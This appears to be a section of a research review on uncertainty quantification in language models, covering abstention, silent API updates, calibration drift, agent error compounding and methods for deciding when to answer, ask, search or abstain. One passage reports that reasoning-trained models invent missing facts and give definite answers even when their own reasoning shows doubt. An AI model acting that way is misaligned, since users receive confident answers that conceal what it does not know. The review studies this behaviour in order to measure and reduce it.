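| Question set | Stable answer | Changeable answer | Stable, with passage | Changeable, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.9% | 34.4% | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| HotpotQA | 36.7% | 28.2% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| MuSiQue | 11.3% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 31.5% |

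The gaps between stable and changeable questions may partly come from outdated answer keys. One set still gave Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, when by 2025 the right answer was Milan. GPT-4o decides when to search the web, and its decisions seemed to depend partly on whether a question's answer could change. Its searches had a correlation of 0.66 with changeability as labeled by humans and 0.77 as measured by the classifier, but no more than 0.36 with uncertainty scores.

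A real search can also return an old or mistaken page that conflicts with what the model has learned. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 without the page and 0.95 after reading it. Each answer has an entropy of only 0.286 bits, so the model looks confident in both cases. If we treat whether the model reads the page as a factor in the chain rule and weight both conditions equally, the total entropy is 1 bit and the page accounts for 0.714 bits of it. A large share reveals the conflict but doesn't show whether the page or the model is out of date. Determining that requires the page's date and information about whether its author was in a position to know.

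*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) cites a finding by Xuan and colleagues that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verifying results could improve their calibration.

### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, facts that may have changed, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. In one example, a dog owner states the dose of a medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, so the model doesn't have to refuse outright.

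Kirichenko and colleagues argue that abstention is harder to define here than for a classifier, where the two classic kinds of uncertainty have a clear meaning. Calculating entropy requires a distribution over right answers, which a question with a false premise lacks. For example, "When does the green sign allow parking?" has no right answer if the only sign is red. Defenders of the classic split can add "there is no green sign" as a possible answer, but someone has to think of such answers first.

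Abstention by the 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, ranged from near-perfect on one dataset to almost none on another, which contained medical questions with missing context. Model size made little difference to abstention. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, which the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed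 the same or got worse.

The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding only correct answers during training encourages definite replies. In one family of models with published intermediate versions, abstention fell after that stage of training. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both types of model.

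A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate could hide small differences but probably don't explain the whole drop, unless they are more common for reasoning models. Newer models may behave differently, since developers can train them to abstain. But the result shows that progress on answerable questions doesn't necessarily carry over to unanswerable ones, so a test set of only answerable questions can miss the problem.

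### A different model under the same name

A service can also change while the requests stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address customers send requests to. It cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 addresses every hour for more than four months by comparing the probabilities of single tokens. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses, and 34 of those changes involved models with public weights. Public weights don't guarantee a stable service, because the company running the model can still change how it runs. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model customers use may no longer be the one the published evaluations describe.

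Even small changes to how a model is run can invalidate an uncertainty estimate. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed and varied only the temperature and the precision of the stored weights. They combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. They then set the conformal threshold under one combination and used it under another.

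Temperature affects the prediction set even without random sampling, because it changes the probabilities. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, so the set excludes the second option even when it is correct.

The table shows average hit rates for eight small models, with a target of 90 per cent. The models generated all the answers at low precision and a temperature of 0.5.

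| Question set | Threshold from the same setting | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Using the highest threshold from all 12 settings restored the target in nearly every case but made the sets larger. This relies on the provider's actual setting being among those tested, which a customer may be unable to check.

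*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on two sets of requests, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects changes in use. It measures drift as the share of requests in the permanent set whose type of outcome changes, such as from answering to abstaining. This measure misses updates that replace a right answer with a wrong one, because both count as answering, so the paper advises checking correctness as well.

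### Errors that build up over an agent's steps

An agent creates some of its own unfamiliar inputs because each step builds on earlier results. Suppose it takes ten steps, reports 95 per cent confidence in each, and gets each step right in 95 per cent of runs. If the errors are independent, about 60 per cent of runs succeed (0.95¹⁰). If all the errors occur in the same runs, 95 per cent succeed. If no run contains more than one error, only 50 per cent succeed. Each step is calibrated in all three cases, so calibration at each step doesn't determine how reliable the whole run is.

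Lin, Lan and colleagues make this point formally, then measure the calibration of four models at several checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. This resembles the problem of a changing mix of requests. An agent that is 10 points underconfident early on and 10 points overconfident later can look calibrated on average, but it will no longer look calibrated if a developer gives it longer tasks.

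*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Oh and colleagues, defines an agent's uncertainty jointly over the whole run, including what the user asked, what the agent did and what its tools returned. A single answer is the special case of a run with one step. The uncertainty in tool results is especially hard to estimate, because the model's own probabilities can't show that a database is out of date.

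Bouchard and Chauhan left out tool results and tested whether scores designed for single answers could predict the success of a run. They used five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks that required tools. The performance of one score, the probability of the tokens in the agent's actions, depended heavily on how they combined the steps. On telecom support tasks, averaging over all the actions instead of using only the first raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini. The margins of error are wide, typically about 0.10, but these differences are larger. Comparing the outcomes or the tools used across repeated runs was often the best method, though it required running the task three more times.

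Other methods try to carry uncertainty forward explicitly from one step to the next. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two of them. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at important steps, and UProp separates uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20 per cent over methods that use only the last step. But both methods need token probabilities, repeated samples or labelled runs, which users of commercial models often don't have. Bouchard and Chauhan tested only adapted versions of SAUP, partly because one form of the original relies on information missing from their data.

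Passing on a single confidence score may not be enough. *LProp* (2026) points out that later steps can treat a tentative result as reliable if they receive it without its uncertainty, and that a score alone leaves out the alternatives. For example, one step might read a blurred sign as "until 18:00" but consider "until 13:00" almost as likely. A confidence of 0.55 indicates that the reading is uncertain, but the agent also needs to know about 13:00 to plan for both times. However, describing every alternative in full makes the input longer and increases the compute needed to process it.

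### Missing knowledge, or no inputs to average over

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* treats epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce. Under that definition, most distribution shift is ordinary epistemic uncertainty. More examples would lower the 30 per cent error rate on rare requests, and a search would find the new parking rule. Beigi and colleagues list shift separately, but one can equally call it a cause of missing knowledge. Defenders of the classic split can add that a model's expected loss on one request doesn't depend on how many people send other requests, so the mix of requests matters only when someone averages over them.

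The opposing argument is that a calibration figure or a 90 per cent hit rate is an average, which has no meaning until someone specifies which requests it covers, and nobody can list what people will ask next year. Single prompts raise the same difficulty. The true distribution of answers covers everyone who might send the same prompt, but many long prompts have only one sender. Researchers therefore have to estimate the distribution from groups of similar prompts, and the result depends on what they count as similar. A language model does assign a probability to every possible text, but those probabilities reflect the text it learned from rather than the requests it will receive.

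The objection that uncertainty can't be measured without a fixed range of inputs is convincing for percentages meant to cover all future use. It is weaker for a particular service over a stated period, since a developer can sample last month's requests and describe them well enough. An estimate based on that sample will eventually become out of date, and nobody knows in advance when.

An experiment could show how long a calibration stays accurate. A developer would keep one model and its settings fixed, calibrate it on one month's requests, and have people mark a random sample of its answers in every later month. Before seeing the marks, the developer would predict each month's error rate from that month's mix of requests alone. If the prediction is 17.5 per cent and the actual rate is close, a simple model of the inputs is good enough, and the errors come from known weaknesses. If the actual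 rate is 25 per cent, the other 7.5 points must have another cause. Asking the first month's questions again, with updated answer keys, would help to identify it. Changed facts would cause errors on those questions too, but new types of request would not.

The case against any model of the inputs would be strongest if part of the error rate stayed unexplained however the researchers grouped the prompts, and if the size of that part in one month didn't help predict its size in the next. If a grouping chosen in advance kept predicting the error rate as new topics arrived, treating a shift in the inputs as ordinary missing knowledge would be enough in practice.

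## Whether separating the sources helps to catch errors

A model split evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit whatever the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. If a user asks for any city in France and the model is split between Paris and Lyon, it should answer with either. If a driver asks about parking without giving the hour, the model should ask for it. If the model lacks the knowledge to determine which of two protein variants a drug targets, it should look the answer up, or abstain if it can't. A system that only compares the entropy with a threshold treats all three requests alike. Separating the sources of uncertainty is useful in practice if it leads to better responses in such cases, or at least catches more wrong answers than a single score does.

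### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), by Goloburda and colleagues, is the most controlled test of single scores. It uses three versions of each question, which differ in the source of uncertainty but keep the topic and answer length similar. The first version has one right answer, so a mistake points to missing knowledge. The second has several acceptable answers. The third leaves out a necessary detail, and the right response is to ask for it. For example, one question asks for an officially recognised Indian language spoken in the Jammu region, which is Dogri. Replacing "the Jammu region" with "that region" makes the question unclear.

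GPT-5 drafted the versions, and annotators accepted, edited or rejected each draft. GPT-5 had particular trouble with the unclear version, often removing too much or too little detail, so the annotators edited 218 of those 592 drafts and rejected 26. The review left 539 complete sets of three versions.

Goloburda and colleagues then tried 16 scoring methods on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. Some methods use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, some measure agreement between sampled answers, and some combine the two. In another method, verbalised confidence, the researchers show the model its own answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct.

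They compared the methods by their prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one rejects answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. A good score removes the wrong answers first, so accuracy rises quickly. With A for the area under this accuracy curve,

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A PRR of 1 means the score puts answers in a perfect order for rejection, 0 means it does no better than random rejection, and a negative value means it does worse. The example used earlier for AUROC had two right answers with uncertainty scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejection.

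| Answers rejected | By the score | At random | Perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 66.7% | 50% | 79.2% |

If we use the averages in place of the areas, the PRR is 16.7/29.2 = 0.57. Goloburda and colleagues also stop after rejecting three quarters of the answers, because a system that rejects every answer is useless.

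The next table gives the average PRR over the five models for some of the methods. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Score | One answer | Several answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
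| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 methods did best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. The two best methods on those questions, semantic density and verbalised confidence, also had the largest drops in performance when questions had several answers. A developer who chooses a method by testing it on ordinary quiz questions may therefore choose the wrong one for mixed requests.

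The losses varied by model. With Llama 3.3 70B, the PRR of verbalised confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076 on questions with several answers. With GPT-4.1 it fell from 0.855 to 0.295, but these figures are less precise because GPT-4.1 made only 28 mistakes on the first version of the questions and 44 on the second. Some scores rose slightly for two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

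Goloburda and colleagues also ran a limited test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using the five methods that need only the model's text. All five did worse whenever another source of uncertainty was present. With all three versions mixed, verbalised confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.422 for GPT-5.6. No other method exceeded 0.385 on the mixture for either model. Verbalised confidence therefore scored highest on the mixture in the newest models tested, although it had been one of the weaker methods on average in the older ones.

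### Two opposite failures

If a model asked to name a desert animal is equally likely to give any of the eight it knows, each has a probability of 1/8, and the uncertainty of its answer is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. With N equally likely right answers, the uncertainty is log₂ N, so a model that learns eight more animals looks less certain, at 4 bits. A model that is equally likely to choose any of eight candidates, only one of which is right, also has 3 bits of uncertainty, but it is wrong seven times out of eight.

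Methods that compare samples have the same problem, because correct answers such as a camel, a scorpion and a lizard appear to contradict each other. Merging all the right answers into one group would reduce the entropy to zero, but that requires knowing which answers are right. The log N argument may also explain the exceptions among the smaller models, since a model that can name only one desert animal will give the same answer every time and its score will stay low.

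Unclear questions have the opposite effect. A model that always takes "the snake in *The Jungle Book*" to mean the one in the 2016 film gives the same name in every sample and looks certain. In the experiment, answers to unclear questions tended to have lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear ones. Changing the uncertainty threshold can't fix both failures, because lowering it catches more unclear questions but also rejects more correct answers to questions that have several.

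The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5 per cent of cases, and three of the five never did. This is partly because the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer", so a model that recognised the missing detail had little room to mention it. The finding that scores stay low on unclear questions may therefore hold less strongly for a chatbot that is free to ask.

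*MAQA* (2024), the source of Goloburda and colleagues' questions, reports a similar comparison. The AUROC of existing scores fell more from single-answer to multi-answer questions than from clear to ambiguous ones. *MAQA* suggests that this is because most ambiguous questions still seem to call for a single answer, so models give one.

### What the probabilities leave out

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why uncertainty scores work on questions with one answer and fail on others. They define epistemic uncertainty as D(p ‖ q), the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p, as in the defence of the two classic kinds of uncertainty. They study questions that have several valid answers however they are worded, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and set aside those that a clarification could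 settle.

If only one answer is right, epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the two answers to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy is 0.881 bits. Whichever answer is right, the model gave it a probability of at most 0.7, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.51 bits.

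Low entropy offers no such guarantee, because the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is at least 6.64 bits. A model that is always this confident and has an average loss of 0.5 bits can therefore be wrong on at most 7.5 per cent of questions. The two results explain why entropy works well for detecting errors on ordinary quiz questions.

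Neither result holds when several answers are valid. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also an even split, but 1 bit if only one answer is right. No score calculated from the model's probabilities alone can distinguish these cases, because the probabilities are the same in both. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for every prediction over K possible answers, the epistemic uncertainty could be zero or at least log₂ K bits, depending on the true distribution.

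An ensemble doesn't solve the problem. If two models each assign probability 1 to a different answer, their mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. But the ensemble's prediction is their average, an even split, which is exactly right if the true distribution is also an even split.

The proof challenges the usual ways of estimating the two classic concepts, but not the concepts themselves, which Tomov and colleagues use to state it. A system could still get around the problem by using more than its answer probabilities. For example, it can examine the wording of the question, try out clarifications or run a search.

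To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers, which is unknown for ordinary questions. They estimated it for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each valid answer together with the question's main words. For the question that asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times. Counts from other text collections gave similar distributions.

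They then measured the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the range of this chance over six models, or over six settings for the ensemble of three different models.

| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA, several answers | AmbigQA, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
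| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores even tended to be lower when the models' epistemic uncertainty was higher. This makes sense, because a model that puts most of its probability on one answer gets a low uncertainty score but is far from the truth when the true distribution is widely spread.

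The scores may still find wrong answers despite these near-random results, because a model can have high epistemic uncertainty even when all its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers the fire question with "heat" 98 per cent of the time, and with "fuel" and "oxygen" 1 per cent each. Every answer is correct, but the model has about 2.75 bits of epistemic uncertainty because its probabilities differ so much from Wikipedia's counts. A user who wanted one component would be satisfied with any of these answers. Goloburda and colleagues count any valid answer as right, and by that standard the scores get less worse when a question has several answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over their five models, fell from 0.79 on questions with one answer to 0.72 on questions with several.

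A newer benchmark, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), provides exact probabilities, so they don't have to be estimated. It uses three simulated worlds, about peer review, leaks of confidential information and companies that default on their debts. Hidden facts determine each outcome, and a short memo reveals only some of them, so the probability of the outcome given the memo can be calculated from the way the world was built. One memo describes a healthcare company with a 0.123 probability of default. The outcome then has 0.538 bits of entropy, which is the lowest expected loss a model can achieve from the memo alone. If a model predicts 0.3, its error adds 0.127 bits to that loss.

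The same construction shows that the unavoidable part is hard to estimate from ordinary data, which contain only one outcome per case. In two of the three worlds, a standard method often overestimated the lowest possible error rate even with 4,000 examples. But ProbabilityBench covers questions with two fixed outcomes and a complete description of the task, so it cannot test whether a score detects an unclear request.

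### Paraphrases, weights and sampling

A direct way to separate sources of uncertainty is to vary one at a time. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) calculate semantic entropy three times for each question. For the first score, which they call input ambiguity, the model answers five paraphrases of the question. For the second, which they call knowledge gaps, five copies of the model with separately trained LoRA add-ons answer the original wording. For the third, which they call decoding randomness, the unmodified model answers the original wording five times with random sampling. They suggest addressing input ambiguity with clarification, knowledge gaps with a search, and decoding randomness with a different sampling method.

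The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers, as AUROC, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K).

| What varied | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Weights | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Random sampling | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

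On trivia, the sampling score was best at catching errors for the smaller model, and the paraphrasing score was best for the larger one. The two scores also worked well together, with 17 per cent of answers wrong when both were low and 83 per cent wrong when both were high. Part of this improvement may come from having ten answers instead of five.

The "input ambiguity" score measures sensitivity to wording, so its name is misleading. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a question, including anything unclear in it. Paraphrases of "Which actor was the voice of the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" could still refer to either film, and a model that always answers for the newer one will score zero. A high score means that the model's answers change with the wording of a question that may be perfectly clear, and asking the user to clarify it would then waste their time.

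The score for weights was no better than guessing in three of the four tests. One likely reason is that the five copies differed only in their add-ons, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had found very little disagreement between such models. The result is therefore weak evidence about missing knowledge as a source of error.

All three scores were weak on arithmetic, and two of them ranked Gemma's wrong answers as more certain than its right ones. This may be partly because Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, and two solutions can share almost every word but end in different numbers. The calibration errors on arithmetic, between 0.81 and 0.93, also suggest that the scores, the marking or both were unsuited to long solutions. Still, Yang and colleagues had also found, in experiments with pictures and arithmetic, that the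 most informative part changes with the task.

*Uncovering Confident Failures* describes comparing several different language models of similar size instead of near-identical copies. Its epistemic term is how much more answers differ between models than between repeated answers from one model. This can expose an error that one model repeats every time. Asked about Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B always answered "The Gangster", while the reference answer is "The Kentuckian". If a second model gave the right film, the disagreement would reveal the problem. But by Tomov and colleagues' argument, two models asked to name a French city would also get a high epistemic score if each always repeated one city and the two cities differed, even though both answers would be correct.

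### Giving an error detector information about ambiguity

Another approach keeps the existing scores and adds a separate estimate of whether the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained small networks to predict wrong answers from uncertainty scores. One network specialises in ambiguous questions and another in clear ones. If a classifier gives a question a probability a of being ambiguous, the combined prediction is

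(1 − a) × (prediction for clear questions) + a × (prediction for ambiguous questions)

The idea is to treat high entropy as a warning when a question is clear and to partly ignore it when the question is ambiguous. The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B. The third column uses the classifier's estimate of ambiguity, and the fourth uses the dataset's labels.

| Scores and questions | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
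|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large when the detector uses a single score and small when it uses all six. With all six, the average PRR over the five models tested on AmbigQA rose from 0.550 to 0.561 with predicted ambiguity and to 0.569 with the ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their networks' settings using the same questions on which they report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look too good.

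Ambiguity is also a doubtful explanation for the gains for single scores. If it were the reason, the true labels should help at least as much as a classifier that is often wrong, but the classifier's estimates usually helped more. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but this hardly explains one result on TriviaQA. A score based on how much seeing one answer changes the next had a PRR of 0.204, which rose to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but was 0.196 with labelled ambiguity. The classifier had probably picked up other signs that an answer was wrong. A weak score lacked these signs, while the full set of six probably contained most of them already.

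The way answers are marked can create a gain, as it did on a third set of questions, where the evidence conflicts. Both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on the ambiguous questions in this set, so any question labelled ambiguous was certain to have its answer marked correct. With all six scores, knowing the label raised the PRR from 0.499 to 0.967.

How answers are marked also affects what counts as a good response. Asked how many levels there are in Pac-Man, a model may answer 256, the total, or 21, after which the difficulty stops rising. The detector predicted a 73.8 per cent chance of error when it used semantic entropy alone. A variant that accounted for ambiguity put the chance at almost zero, because either number counts as correct. Goloburda and colleagues would want the model to ask for clarification if it could not answer the question without it. A detector that does well on AmbigQA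 may therefore lead a system to answer where their test requires it to ask a question.

### Answer, ask, look up or abstain

A system has to decide what to do as well as detect errors. *Why Don't You Know?* compares single scores and does not include a method that separates the sources. A few other studies test that decision.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, a model gives ten answers to a question. It then reads all ten and follows written instructions to ask the user to clarify if the answers address different interpretations of the question, abstain if they contradict each other on the facts, and otherwise answer. The table compares this method with answering directly and with choosing among the three options without seeing the ten answers. The range in the last column covers three versions of the instructions.

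| Model | Direct answer | Options only | Options and ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 29.5% | 39.8–52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.8–60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 58.8–63.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 68.4–69.8% |

These figures exclude questions on which the model abstained, so a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and then learns to abstain on 40 of its mistakes reaches 67 per cent without getting any more answers right. Abstention accounts for most of the gain in the Qwen models. For Gemini, the strongest of the four, permission to ask or abstain added 8.3 points, and the ten samples added only 1.0 to 2.4 more. The researchers also report that the models still had trouble telling when to ask from when to abstain, which separating the sources should make easier.

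*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* takes a simpler approach. At each step of a shopping or household task, the agent gives one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how far the request lacks important details. If the second number reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user a question. For example, it should ask when the user requests "a shirt" without giving a colour or size, but not when the choice is difficult only because the shop has many similar shirts.

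Half of the tasks had missing details, and the study used F1 to measure how well agents asked questions on those tasks and not on the others. On the household tasks, the two-number method's average F1 across five models was 73 per cent higher than that of an agent that stated one overall confidence, and 36 per cent higher than that of an agent that also remembered its earlier confidence. The two-number method had the highest F1 with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks. However, only this method has a rule that tells the agent to ask a question when the score is high, and its prompt draws attention to missing details. Part of the gain may come from these changes rather than from separating the numbers.

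Other methods combine a score with a judgement of the question itself. *CLAIM* (2026) notes that entropy can be high when a question is answerable under reasonable assumptions, and low when essential information is missing. It therefore combines the entropy with a model's check of the question for missing details. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) tries to trace uncertainty to particular parts of a question, which would help a system decide what to ask about. AmbigQA does not mark which words are unclear, so the test on it only shows whether the total score identifies ambiguous questions.

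None of these studies lets a system choose among all four responses. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* and CircleClar both leave searching for later work, though CircleClar chose among answering, asking and abstaining better than prompted models in most of its tests. It remains largely untested whether systems can tell a missing detail that the user knows from a missing fact that a search could supply, which is where separating the sources matters most.

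### The price in model calls

Separating the sources usually requires generating more text. The table counts calls to the model itself for one question, including the call for its main answer if the method needs that answer.

| Method | Calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for action and request | 1 per step | None |
| Verbalised confidence | 2 | None |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11 | A model to group the answers |
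| Error detector with predicted ambiguity | At least 11 | Labelled questions and training |
| Model reads its own ten samples | 11, or 22 if it asks and repeats the process | None |
| Paraphrases, weights and sampling | 15 | A model to write paraphrases, and five trained add-ons |
| CircleClar with two candidate answers | 29 | None |

Dozens of calls may be acceptable for a single important question, but an agent that drew ten extra answers at each of 50 steps would make 500 extra calls. Sampling can also slow down a conversation, although a system can generate the samples in parallel.

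A first check that takes little compute could limit the number of calls. *The DECK Taxonomy* points out that most teams use only a judge model and have no principled basis for deciding when to add a score that takes more compute. It sorts errors into four groups by whether repeated answers agree and whether the model gave its tokens high probabilities. Each group requires a different combination of scores. This can help teams choose a detector without first determining where the uncertainty came from, much as Mucsányi and colleagues recommended choosing a score for each task.

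In the two comparisons that add few or no calls, separating the sources helped by very different amounts. Adding information about ambiguity to an error detector that already had six scores improved it by about 0.01 in PRR. Giving an agent a separate number for the request improved its decisions about when to ask by much more, at one call per step. The evidence for separation is therefore stronger for deciding when to ask than for finding wrong answers. For finding wrong answers, verbalised confidence is the method to try first on the intended model, since it needs only one extra call and was the best of the five methods tested on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 when all three kinds of question were mixed.
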